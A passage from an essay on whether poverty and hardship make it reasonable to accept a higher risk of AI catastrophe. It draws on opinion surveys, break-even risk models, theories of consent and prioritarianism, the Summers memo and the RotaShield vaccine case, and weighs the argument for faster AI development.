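That is a large difference between individuals, but it can't explain much of the difference between countries. Bouchouicha and Vieider estimate that risk tolerance is only about a third of a standard deviation higher in a very poor country than in a rich one. If a standard deviation is about 2.5 points on the 0–10 scale, and the American relationship holds elsewhere, this would raise the poorer country's support for AI by less than 0.2 points. By comparison, average support in Jones's survey fell from 0.99 to 0.46 in two years,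 presumably without much change in Americans' attitudes to risk. Within a country, the effect of income through risk tolerance would be even smaller.

The relationship may not be causal either. Men in the survey supported AI 0.67 points more than women did, and men usually describe themselves as more willing to take risks. Jones also found that older Americans were slightly more supportive than younger ones, unlike in Pew's survey, and that the young were turning against AI faster. If this pattern spread to other countries, a young population would no longer make a country more favourable to AI.

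### From liking products to accepting a risk of catastrophe

Most of these questions concern "products and services using AI" or AI in daily life, so someone can say AI excites her and still believe that nobody should build a superintelligence. The poll reported by GZERO included the optimistic countries, and many of its respondents were anxious about AI taking control.

One experiment comes somewhat closer to measuring a trade-off. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people from harm by AI or to promote innovation, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

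People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Within countries, respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others.

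The same pattern appears when people have to weigh safety against progress. People in several poorer countries put somewhat less weight on safety, but so do elites within countries. Support for regulating AI at all rose with income and education, however, so elite respondents may want rules that leave more room for innovation. The proposals concerned AI at work, in policing and in war, so Indians who chose innovation were not accepting a stated risk of human extinction.

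Australian researchers have asked about catastrophe more directly. Noetel (2026) reports that 80% of Australians would back a ten-year delay in AI development if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would reject even a 1% risk. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of the 933 people in the same survey said AI should be at least as safe as commercial flying, and it puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. Few respondents are likely to have had that number in mind, and a risk per flight is hard to compare with the risk of a single event that could kill everyone. The answers about delay and the 1% risk are more informative because those questions stated the odds.

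They are also far more cautious than the economic models predict. Even with gamma at 2, the average American's break-even risk for a 50-fold rise in consumption was 14%, while half of these Australians would not accept 1%. They may doubt that the gains will come, or care about their children and humanity's future in ways the models leave out. They also lose nothing by telling a pollster that a risk is unacceptable.

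Bostrom's arithmetic can be used to work out when someone who cares only about how long she lives should back the delay. Suppose she has 40 years left on average and faces the same risk of death every year. Waiting ten years makes the launch safer, but she has about a 22% chance of dying first. The delay is worth it to her only if successful AI would add less than about ten years to her life. On the same assumptions, a patient who expects to live two more years should oppose the delay if AI would add even six weeks. The 80% who back the delay therefore either expect fairly modest gains in lifespan or care about more than their own lifespan.

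This makes the question an unusually good test of whether hardship changes how much risk people will accept. If very ill people think mostly of themselves and expect AI to help them in time, they should oppose the delay far more often than healthy people. Poor people should oppose it more often than rich people only if they expect to share in the gains. But no published survey appears to have broken down the acceptable risk of catastrophe by income, or measured it in a poor country.

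Australian opinion is also a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64% of Australians think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Most other polls that ask directly how safe AI should be were also conducted in rich countries. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems, cites YouGov polls in which 87% of Britons said they would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. Indians or Nigerians might well give more permissive answers, as the experiment on regulation suggests for India. Or they might like AI products more than Australians do but be just as unwilling to risk a catastrophe.

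## Consent, shared risk and priority for the worst off

Even a perfect poll of how much risk people would accept could not settle whether to launch superintelligence, because people who disagree about the risk would all be bound by the same decision, which could kill them.

### One launch for everyone

Suppose that successful AI would make anyone's life worth 10 and that a catastrophe would make it worth nothing. Comfortable people's lives are currently worth 6, so they break even at a 40% risk of catastrophe. Worse-off people's lives are worth 3.5, so they break even at 65%. Suppose also that everyone agrees the actual risk is 50%.

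Nobody can opt out of an AI launch that could kill everyone, so whether it goes ahead depends on the method of collective decision. If people could gamble separately, they would not need to agree. The worse-off would take the gamble and the comfortable would decline, much as one young Gambian leaves for Europe while his neighbour stays at home.

| Decision rule | Worse-off people are 45% of the population | Worse-off people are 55% |
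|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No launch | Launch |
| Veto for each group | No launch | No launch |
| Highest total expected value | Launch | Launch |

The gamble raises the expected value of a worse-off person's life by 1.5 and lowers a comfortable person's by 1, so the total favours a launch even when the worse-off are a minority.

That total depends on more than people's preferences. Break-even risk depends only on the ratio between a person's present life and her life after a success, so we can't use it to judge how much her gain matters compared with someone else's. If AI would take worse-off people from 1.75 to 5, they would still break even at 65%, but they would gain half as much from the gamble. The total would then favour no launch in both columns. Choosing a rule, or comparing the two groups' gains, requires a moral judgement, which a survey of break-even risks can't provide.

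The case for a veto starts from ordinary morality. Haines, in an essay on duties between people who share no institutions, argues that if harming someone requires her consent, so does exposing her to a non-negligible risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he may jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car.

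In medicine, each patient can refuse a risky treatment. If the same rule applied to superintelligence, any one of eight billion people could stop the launch. Häggström takes this problem from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks individual vetoes would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. But Hansson would not call anything weaker informed consent, because some people would be unable to opt out. Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent instead, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In his later reply to Bostrom, he asks for at least a solid majority of the world's population.

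A majority vote protects people much less than a veto would. If 60% of people were worse off, they could approve a launch that the other 40% considered a bad bet with their lives. Most voters would live in low- and middle-income countries, so rich countries could lose the vote if hardship made people accept more risk.

A veto also treats waiting as the neutral choice, even though a patient who dies during the delay didn't consent to it either. Still, there is good reason to demand more agreement for a launch than for a delay, because most people can accept the gamble later if they wait, but nobody can withdraw from a catastrophe. That does little to help someone who has only months left.

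People would also need to know how many gambles they were accepting. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would tolerate a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, a number Aaronson calls his "Faust parameter". If companies instead treated 2% as acceptable for each new model, the total risk would pass 50% after 35 releases.

### Bostrom's prioritarian argument

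Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom illustrates it with a $100 bill that could go to a poor person or to a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. Even if the money would help both equally, a prioritarian would give it to the poor person.

Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because worse-off people have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or ill may die before the odds improve. This last reason doesn't apply to poor people who are young and healthy.

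The argument also depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom considers four ways in which length of life might matter.

| What makes someone badly off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | Old and ill people | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | Young people | Later |
| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, older people on the whole | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
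| Dying before about 70 | Young people | Later |

Bostrom rejects the second view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a condition that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the child has the stronger claim just because she has lived less. He also rejects the idea that a life is full at about 70, since old age is unappealing largely because of illness, loneliness and other problems that successful AI might remove.

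The third view is harder to apply in poor countries. High infant mortality there makes a newborn's expected total lifespan shorter than a young adult's, so extra weight for short lives might go to babies as well as to old people. Bostrom leaves the net effect open, although it matters a good deal for an argument about the world's worst-off people.

All four views rank people by how they would fare without superintelligence. After a catastrophe, the ranking could be very different. A girl who died in it at five would have had a much shorter life than her grandmother who died in it at 80, and the girl might have reached 80 if nobody had launched. Someone who cares most about people with short lives therefore has a strong reason to fear what an early launch could do to children. Bostrom discusses this danger to the young only when he considers the view that a life is full at 70.

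### Prospects before the gamble and outcomes after it

A prioritarian can give extra weight to people with poor prospects before the gamble, or to people whose lives turn out badly after it. This choice can reverse the conclusion about whether to take the gamble.

One simple way to give priority to the worst off is to take the square root of the value of each life. Raising a life from 0 to 1 then counts for 1, while raising one from 9 to 10 counts for only 0.16. Someone who cares about prospects takes the square root of each person's expected value, while someone who cares about outcomes takes the square root of the value of each life in each possible future and then averages over the futures.

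The table shows the highest risk each method would accept in the example.

| Population | No priority | Priority for poor prospects | Priority for bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half comfortable, half worse off | 52.5% | 53.3% | 32% |
| All worse off | 65% | 65% | 41% |
| All comfortable | 40% | 40% | 23% |

If people with poor prospects get priority, the mixed population should accept the 50% risk, as Bostrom's argument would suggest. But this priority raises the highest risk worth taking by less than one percentage point. It may matter more for when to take the risk, because the ill have much less time to wait.

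If bad outcomes get priority, the same population should refuse the gamble. A catastrophe would leave everyone at zero, where each lost unit of welfare counts most, so giving priority to the badly off means giving that outcome great weight.

In the second row, where everyone is worse off, everyone would want to take the gamble at 50%, yet a planner who followed the outcome version would forbid it. It seems odd to refuse people a gamble they all want out of concern for those same people. A defender could answer that allowing the gamble would have an even chance of killing them all, and that the good odds beforehand would not compensate them for dying.

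The outcome version doesn't always favour caution, because the present world has terrible outcomes too. A baby who dies of diarrhoea ends up as badly off as one who dies in an AI catastrophe. Suppose a worse-off person's 3.5 is an average of two equally likely futures, one worth 7 and one in which she dies almost at once. For a population of such people, the risk acceptable under the outcome version rises from 41% to 58%, so the planner would launch. A planner who gives priority to bad outcomes therefore needs to know how badly lives go without AI, and whether anyone could prevent the worst outcomes by other means.

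Neither version of prioritarianism captures what is distinctive about everyone dying together. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 50% chance of killing everyone would then be equivalent to killing a randomly chosen half of humanity for certain. Both versions treat these cases as equally bad, because each person has an even chance of dying either way. Many people would see a large difference, since humanity is certain to survive only in the second case. If everyone knew in advance who would die, the version that gives priority to people with poor prospects would count the second case as worse, because the victims would have no chance of surviving.

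### Consent from people with few alternatives

Suppose that a woman whose present life is worth 4 agrees to a 50% risk. If somebody gave her an existing medicine that raised this value to 6, her break-even risk would fall from 60% to 40% and she would refuse. Her agreement depends on other people's failure to help her, so it is troubling for them to rely on it.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer discusses a similar problem in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). According to merjet46's chapter summary, *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), every society blocks some exchanges, such as the sale of people, votes and exemptions from military service. Walzer's list also includes desperate exchanges, and he treats minimum wages and workplace safety rules as ways to prevent them. Under such rules, a hungry worker can't accept a dangerous job at any wage, even if she is willing.

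*The Double Bind Revisited* (2025) associates Walzer with the view that some markets are wrong because of the kind of good for sale, whether or not the seller chooses freely. Desperate exchanges fit this view poorly because the seller's situation is what makes them wrong. The two objections have different consequences for AI. If human survival is something nobody may trade away, a billionaire's consent is as invalid as a beggar's. If the problem is desperation, helping the beggar could make her consent valid.

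In *Noxious Markets*, the philosopher Debra Satz names four things that can make a market objectionable: extreme harm, damage to people's standing as equals, poor information or decisions made on someone else's behalf, and vulnerability. Her example of vulnerability is a very poor person who sells an asset at a "fire sale" price. The sale may improve his life, but nobody with a decent alternative would accept the terms.

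A gamble on superintelligence would do badly by most of these standards. It could kill people who never agreed to it, parents would be choosing for their children, and nobody knows the odds. Vulnerability is only one of the problems, so making everyone comfortable would not solve the others.

Doubts about a desperate exchange don't necessarily justify a ban. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2013), a political philosophy blog, considers a peasant who wants to sell a kidney because his family will otherwise starve. On this account, the unfairness comes from how wealth and power were distributed before the sale, so it would be premature to conclude that the sale should be illegal. *Just Market Exchanges* argues, in effect, that even a deal without force or fraud can take unfair advantage of desperation. Both points can be true. The buyer may be exploiting the peasant, and a law that only stops the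 sale may still leave his family hungry.

The peasant gives up only his own kidney, whereas a gamble on AI also puts other people at risk. Even if a desperate person's consent to that gamble is valid, it covers only her own share of the risk.

### Adaptive preferences and paternalism

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that long deprivation can lead people to want only what they think they can get. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Someone who has never had enough food or schooling may say she is content, so her satisfaction is a poor guide to how well she lives. Satz similarly points out that markets can shape people as well as serve them, for instance by teaching women to be docile.

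Adaptive preferences may make poor people too reluctant to gamble. If a woman has learned to rate a life worth 4 as worth 6, her break-even risk falls from 60% to 40%. If she also can't imagine a life better than 7, it falls to 14%. Deprivation would make her too willing to gamble only if it had led her to believe that her own life counts for little. If she rated her life at 2, her break-even risk would be 80%.

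So an outsider who distrusts poor people's preferences can't simply dismiss them when they accept a risk and respect them when they refuse one. Correcting their preferences is also risky. The hospital patients over 80 valued their remaining time more than their surrogate decision-makers supposed, and an official who "corrected" the patients' answers would have made them less accurate.

The usual objection to such corrections is that they are paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their own good. Both sides of the argument about AI can be paternalistic, whether by telling a dying man that he doesn't really want a risky cure or by launching superintelligence against people's wishes because a model shows that they would benefit. Häggström fears that some readers of Bostrom might do the latter.

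A government that blocks an AI launch to protect other people isn't being paternalistic. If a taxi passenger is willing to let the driver jump a bridge with two other people in the car, stopping her doesn't insult her judgement, because the other passengers' safety is reason enough.

### The Summers memo

Economists and health officials have already faced the question of whether poorer people should bear more risk. In December 1991, Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo about moving polluting industries to poor countries. *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (1991), the version that circulated, argues that the costs of pollution depend partly on earnings lost to illness and death, and so are lowest where wages are lowest. It calls the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". It adds that polluting clean places costs little because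 the first increments of pollution probably do little harm, and that demand for a clean environment rises with income.

The memo's example of the last point is a chemical that slightly raises the risk of prostate cancer. According to the memo, people will worry about it more in a country where they live long enough to get prostate cancer than in one where a fifth of children die before age five. By the same reasoning, an AI catastrophe is a smaller loss to someone who would soon have died anyway.

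Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001) reports that Lant Pritchett, a young economist, wrote the memo. He says he meant the passage as an "ironic aside" in a longer criticism of a draft report, and that someone later removed the context and leaked the rest. Summers took responsibility for what he had signed, but called the basic sentiment "obviously all wrong".

The flaw is easiest to see when lives are valued in money. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, while the answers of poor adults surveyed in Ghana and Kenya implied a value of $79,000. By those figures, moving a factory that kills one person from Ohio to Ghana would count as a saving of more than $9.9 million, although someone would still die. Most of the difference between the two values reflects how much money people have.

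The leaked passage also doesn't require anyone to ask or pay the people near the dump. They get sick while the company and its customers keep the savings. It would be more defensible to argue that a poor country may reasonably accept a dirty factory because its own people need the jobs. The memo ends with a warning that moral objections to trade in pollution would also count against every World Bank proposal for freer trade. But a country that agrees to pollution after weighing it against the wages is in a very different position from one that merely receives the waste.

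The argument from break-even risk resembles the more defensible one, because it compares each person's possible loss with her own possible gain and does not put a dollar price on her life. It would become the memo's argument if a company used poor people's tolerance of risk to justify a launch that mainly enriched its shareholders.

### RotaShield

The first rotavirus vaccine suggests the opposite danger. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and infects nearly all children, rich or poor, but most of those it kills are poor. American regulators licensed the vaccine, RotaShield, in 1998, and 600,000 children received it within nine months, according to *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021). Doctors then found about one extra case of intussusception, a dangerous bowel obstruction, for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)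 halted its use, and the manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew it in 1999.

*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) considers this decision prudent for the United States, where rotavirus killed only 20–60 children a year, but very harmful for Africa and Asia, where it killed about 500,000. The table gives rough figures per million infants. The American figures are based on four million births a year. The African and Asian figures are based on all 130 million births worldwide, which understates the death rate in the poorest countries.

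| Per million infants | United States | Poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without a vaccine | 5–15 | 3,800 |
| Deaths the vaccine would prevent | At most 5–15 | 1,900 |
| Extra bowel obstructions | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths from those obstructions | Few | Up to 25 |

The figure of 1,900 deaths prevented is based on the vaccine being 50% effective, the lower end of what later vaccines achieved in Africa and Asia. The figure of 25 deaths caused is based on a quarter of obstructions being fatal, which *Acute intestinal intussusception among children under five years of age*, a study from Burkina Faso, gives as the upper limit in developing countries. The side effect is deadlier where hospitals are poor, so hardship increases both the harm and the benefit of the gamble. Even so, the vaccine would have prevented more than 70 deaths for each one it caused.

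Drawing on meeting transcripts and interviews, *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012) shows that American officials considered these numbers but also wanted to preserve public confidence in vaccination during several unrelated controversies. They foresaw the consequences abroad but did not intend them. The CDC even advised other countries to keep studying RotaShield, Braine reports in *Rotavirus vaccine introduction in Mexico sets precedent*, but Wyeth had stopped making it, so no further trials were possible.

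Some researchers in the affected countries objected to having so little say. Irene Pérez-Schael, who worked in Venezuela, complained in *Future of research into rotavirus vaccine* that politicians and health authorities didn't recognise that inaction has consequences too. Her letter was printed alongside one by Walker, Akramuzzaman and Lanata (2001). She wanted a trial in a country with high mortality, partly because the American estimate of the side effect might not apply there. Evidence from later vaccines supports her caution about the estimate. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that they caused 1–6 extra obstructions per 100,000 infants in richer countries, but data from seven African countries showed no significant increase.

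Bhan and Green say that the failure to test and use RotaShield in developing countries may have led to millions of deaths. The toll could have been that high only if the vaccine would have reached most poor children quickly. Preventing half of 500,000 deaths a year for ten years would have saved 2.5 million lives. But MIT Technology Review (1999) had warned before the vaccine's withdrawal that poor countries might wait many years for it because of the cost. Two newer vaccines arrived in 2006 and the World Health Organization recommended rotavirus vaccination worldwide in 2009, yet by July 2011 no low-income country had added one to its national programme. The actual loss of life was probably large but well below the theoretical maximum.

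The memo alone might lead someone to demand the same safety standard everywhere, so that rich countries don't treat poor people's lives as worth less. But RotaShield shows that applying an American standard everywhere can also kill poor children, when they have much more to gain from a vaccine than American children do. The two cases differ mainly in who benefits. The vaccine protected the same children it endangered, while the pollution would have harmed people who might receive nothing for it.

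An AI launch could resemble either case, depending on who shares in the gains, but its danger would spread further than in either. Bangladesh could have used RotaShield while the United States did not, and could have stopped if too many infants fell ill. Any country that launched superintelligence would put other countries at risk too. The RotaShield case is a good reason to ask poor countries how a delay would harm them, and to let them adopt AI tools whose dangers stay within their borders, even if richer countries consider those tools too risky.

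## The argument that poverty justifies faster AI development

The RotaShield case shows that caution in a rich country can lead to deaths in poor ones. Some people fear that slowing AI development would do the same on a much larger scale, so they want companies and governments to speed it up. Their argument goes further than the claim that a poor person has a high break-even risk, because faster development would expose everyone to the danger from AI.

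### Pessimism as a luxury

The popular version of the argument is that only comfortable people are free to worry about AI. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) describes developing countries that hope to skip entire stages of technology development. A column in the South China Morning Post makes a similar case. According to Smith's *AI Pessimism is a Luxury the Global South Cannot Afford*, an AI-generated summary of the column, the columnist thinks that countries with urgent needs in farming, health and education can't wait for perfect rules or risk-free systems.

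The digital anthropologist Payal Arora expressed the same idea in *Fear is a privilege*, an interview with Abdelsattar (2025). "It's a luxury to be pessimistic," she said, arguing that Westerners think about what they might lose while people elsewhere think about what they might gain. Mobile data in India used to be prohibitively expensive and is now among the cheapest in the world, so young Indians have seen technology improve their lives. In *The privilege of pessimism*, Arora (2025) accepts that fears about new technology are legitimate but sees a moral duty to hope.

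Arora's examples include single mothers in the Philippines who make short films with AI, and Venezuelan refugees who use it to create content for small online businesses. None of these uses involves superintelligence. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu rejects the view that only rich people need to worry about the dangers of more powerful AI.

The idea that concern about extinction grows with income predates the debate about AI. In 1995, the economists Andrea Baranzini and François Bourguignon used a growth model to link a country's level of development to attitudes toward extinction risk. In *Longtermism*, Naudé interprets their model as showing that these are the concerns of rich countries and rich technology elites. The logic is similar to that of Jones's model, in which a richer person has a more valuable life to protect and less need for extra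 consumption. But even if richer people worry more about extinction, that isn't evidence of how large the risk is, and poor people are exposed to it too.

Naudé argues against longtermism, the view that altruists should mainly serve the vast numbers of people who may live in the future. He fears that it would divert money from development aid, and he quotes one proponent's claim that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. He therefore sides with those who put present poverty first, but he doesn't advocate faster AI and urges African governments not to get caught up in the hype about it.

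A complete argument for acceleration needs five premises:

1. Poverty does grave harm now.
2. Transformative AI would relieve that harm soon.
3. The gains would reach poor people.
4. No safer route offers comparable gains.
5. Delay costs more than the safety it buys.

### Present harm and the hope of quick relief

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. About five million children under five die each year, most of them in poorer countries. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly nine out of ten 10-year-olds can't read a simple text, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Opponents of acceleration can accept all this and still object that an AI catastrophe would kill the same children. The premise establishes that relief is urgent, but not how much risk is acceptable to achieve it.

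The second premise has some impressive support. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) suggests that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. They have too few doctors, agricultural experts and skilled officials, and training more can take generations. AI could make some of that expertise available by phone. AI is also spreading unusually fast. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet took 20, but middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

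Some results are already visible. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 each. Kenyan courts used AI to assign more than 10,000 cases to mediators, which helped reduce a backlog. AI tutoring has improved learning in several countries.

These gains are modest compared with ending poverty. The World Bank acknowledges that definitive evidence of faster growth or better services at scale is hard to find. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

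An advocate of acceleration could answer that transformative AI would do far more than today's weak systems. That may be true, but the World Bank's optimism isn't evidence for it, because "a decade instead of a century" is a claim about adapting tools much like those that exist now. Any claim about what transformative AI would do for a village, and how soon, is a forecast.

Slow physical work could also delay the benefits, much as Jones expects tasks AI can't do to hold back growth. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack reliable internet access. A superintelligence might design cheaper power stations, but people would still have to build them and run cables to the schools.

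### Who would receive the gains

The World Bank's estimates for jobs look encouraging for poorer countries.

| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| AI could make workers meaningfully more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

So poorer countries would get nearly the same boost with less than a third of the disruption. But this comparison counts shares of jobs, and the same percentage gain in productivity adds less income where workers produce less. If AI makes a worker 10% more productive, that is worth $200 a year in a job that produces $2,000 and $6,000 in one that produces $60,000. People in poorer countries may also use AI less. The World Bank expects a much smaller effect on productivity there than in advanced economies if AI exposure and adoption stay at current levels.

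Poorer countries also lag on other measures of readiness. Over 80 governments had a published AI strategy by the middle of 2026, but among the 25 low-income countries Rwanda was alone in having one. Faizan (2026) reports that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 52% in South Asia and 38% in Africa. According to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*, Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, and the International Monetary Fund considers access to computing power and data infrastructure critical in determining which countries benefit. Countries can rent computing power from abroad, so the gap in data centre capacity matters less than the others, at least while foreign companies are willing to sell. In *Don’t expect the rising tide of AI to lift all boats*, Rowley (2026) expects economies linked to high-tech supply chains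 to do well and much of the rest of the world to face unequal outcomes.

UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) cites the Industrial Revolution as a worrying precedent. In 1800, most countries were poor, life expectancy was below 40 and there was almost no income gap between regions. Steam power and mechanised production then made some countries rich and left others behind. An advocate of faster AI development could draw a different lesson from this history, since few people today would wish that industrialisation had never happened. But the benefits took generations to reach the descendants of the people it left behind. If AI followed that pattern, its gains would reach poor people eventually, but the argument that poverty justifies faster development depends on those gains arriving soon.

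Poor people could also end up worse off than they would have been without AI. Bangladesh, like other Asian countries before it, reduced poverty by employing many people in factories. Dong, in *Why Bangladesh could be last hurrah for Asia's development model*, suggests that AI may close this route to later countries. A government could still tax what automated factories produce, but Dong compares that to living off natural resources, which often goes with political instability. Chowdhury, in *AI can be a great leveller for the Global South*, is more hopeful, citing Bangladesh's use of AI in health care, education and rural services. Both could be right about the same country if AI improved clinics in some districts and eliminated factory jobs in others.

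People who are unsure of sharing in the gains from AI have reason to accept much less risk. Under logarithmic utility, the woman who lives on a fiftieth of American consumption has a break-even risk of 65% for a 50-fold gain. If she has only an even chance of receiving that gain when AI succeeds, and otherwise stays as poor as she is, her break-even risk falls to 48%. If her chance is one in ten, it falls to 16%, which is below the 39% for an average American who is sure of her share.

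### Safer ways to reduce poverty

The argument's weakest premise is probably that no safer route offers comparable gains. Much of the best evidence that AI helps poor people comes from tools that don't need the most advanced models. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. He recommends small, cheap tools adapted to local conditions. Arora likewise told Abdelsattar that poorer countries should focus less on building AI and more on applying it well.

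A very capable system can still give bad advice if it doesn't fit local conditions. One medical tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data came from high-income countries. Nigerian data would probably have helped more than a larger model trained on American patients. Grigorian notes in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that high public debt also leaves governments little room for expensive AI policies, but thinks they can adopt existing technology.

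A person can thus favour both faster adoption of AI in poor countries and slower development of the most powerful systems. The two are partly linked, because today's cheap models build on earlier frontier models, and a long halt would eventually slow the supply of better ones. The World Bank also warns that the share of notable new models that are open for others to use has been falling since 2020. Still, most existing tools haven't yet reached most of the people who could use them, so poor countries could make progress for years without any advance at the frontier.

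Escaping poverty doesn't require transformative AI. Every country that is rich today became so with electricity, vaccines, schools and trade. Some other benefits may require it. A cure for ageing or decades of 10% growth would probably take systems that can do the work of whole laboratories and industries, and the abilities that make such systems useful also make them dangerous.

Cash is another alternative. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. Giving each of them another dollar a day would cost about $290 billion a year, roughly a quarter of 1% of world output, not counting the cost of finding them and delivering the money. The World Bank describes how algorithms that used mobile phone data to identify poor people in Bangladesh fell short. Paying a dollar a day to all 3.7 billion people who live on less than $8.30 a day, without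 trying to find the poorest, would cost $1.35 trillion a year, or just over 1% of world output.

An extra dollar a day raises consumption by half for a person who lives on $2 a day. That is far less than a 50-fold gain, but it adds no risk of extinction.

Rich countries could have sent poor people money long ago and didn't. A poor woman who expects no such help may reasonably prefer to take her chances with AI. A rich government can't use the same argument for faster AI development, because it could send the money itself.

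Ordinary economic growth is the largest alternative to AI. Jones's simplest model assumes that growth stops when the AI is off, which makes AI look better than it should. Houlden's extension of the model, on the Effective Altruism Forum, lets consumption grow by 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. In one case, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, and in another the society should never switch the AI on. The effect is smaller in most other cases, especially where AI would bring growth of 30% a year, because 2% is so much less.

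Growth without AI matters even more to poor people. The table compares their lives 30 years from now, assuming logarithmic utility and that successful AI would still multiply their present consumption by 50.

| Growth without AI | Break-even risk at a fiftieth of US consumption | Break-even risk at the US average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 39% |
| 2% a year | 55% | 33% |
| 6% a year | 36% | 22% |

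Few countries have sustained growth of 6% a year per person for 30 years, though China and South Korea have come close or done better. A poor woman in a country growing that fast would have less reason to gamble on AI than an American whose economy had stopped growing. The World Bank says average growth in developing economies is at its weakest in three decades, which strengthens the argument for AI in countries whose growth has stalled.

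The problem with factory jobs greatly affects the woman's break-even risk. Suppose her country would grow by 6% a year without AI, but successful AI would end this growth by replacing factory workers. Suppose also that she has an even chance of receiving the 50-fold gain and otherwise stays at her present consumption. Her break-even risk is then only 5%.

### What a year of delay costs

Advocates of acceleration often doubt that a delay would make AI much safer. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safe largely because engineers and doctors learned from using them, so advocates expect a long pause mainly to interrupt that learning. This is a reasonable account of those technologies, but after a plane crash, investigators can study the wreckage and engineers can improve other aircraft. The worst AI failure might leave no one to do this. AI also fails in small ways that people can learn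 from, so the disagreement is about whether these failures give enough warning of a fatal one.

One can estimate, in years of life, how much safer a delay would have to make AI to be worthwhile. If people have about 40 years left on average, extinction would deprive the 8.2 billion people now alive of about 330 billion years. The table shows how much extra extinction risk would be worth running to get various benefits one year sooner. It assumes that a child who dies loses 60 years. For consumption, it uses logarithmic utility and the IDinsight survey in Ghana and Kenya, in which a year of life was worth about 4.6 years' consumption.

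| Benefit that arrives a year sooner | Gain in years of life, or their equivalent | Extra risk of extinction it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| An end to all deaths under five | 300 million | 0.09 percentage points |
| Consumption doubles for the 3.7 billion on less than $8.30 a day | 560 million | 0.17 points |
| Consumption rises 50-fold for the same people | 3.1 billion | 0.95 points |

A small change in the risk of extinction outweighs even these enormous benefits. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points. That is about twice the extra risk that the largest gain in the table would justify taking to launch a year sooner. A doubling of consumption, together with the end of child deaths, would favour launching only once the risk had fallen to about 3%. The 50-fold rise would favour launching at about 10%.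 If safety research didn't reduce the risk, there would be no reason to wait.

Bostrom's limit for the average person was higher, at 19%, because his model counts lives that last for centuries. A retired banker in Zurich would benefit from such a long life as much as a farmer in Malawi, so the largest part of the case for speed is about postponing death. Poverty strengthens the case only modestly unless AI makes poor people very rich.

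Houlden's version of Jones's model gives some idea of how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Suppose AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and a six-month pause would lower that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In most cases the pause makes people slightly worse off, by around 0.4% of the value of the future. It makes them better off, by up to 3.3%, only if gamma is low and either they discount the future little or the pause cuts the risk by a tenth. Houlden also tried to find the ideal length of a pause, but reported in August 2025 that the code contained an error and that the corrected results favour some pauses the original results did not.

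### Whether growth itself makes people safer

Another argument for speed is that faster growth might lower the total risk of extinction, because richer societies spend more on safety. This argument doesn't depend on accepting more risk for the sake of the poor. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner develop it in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024).

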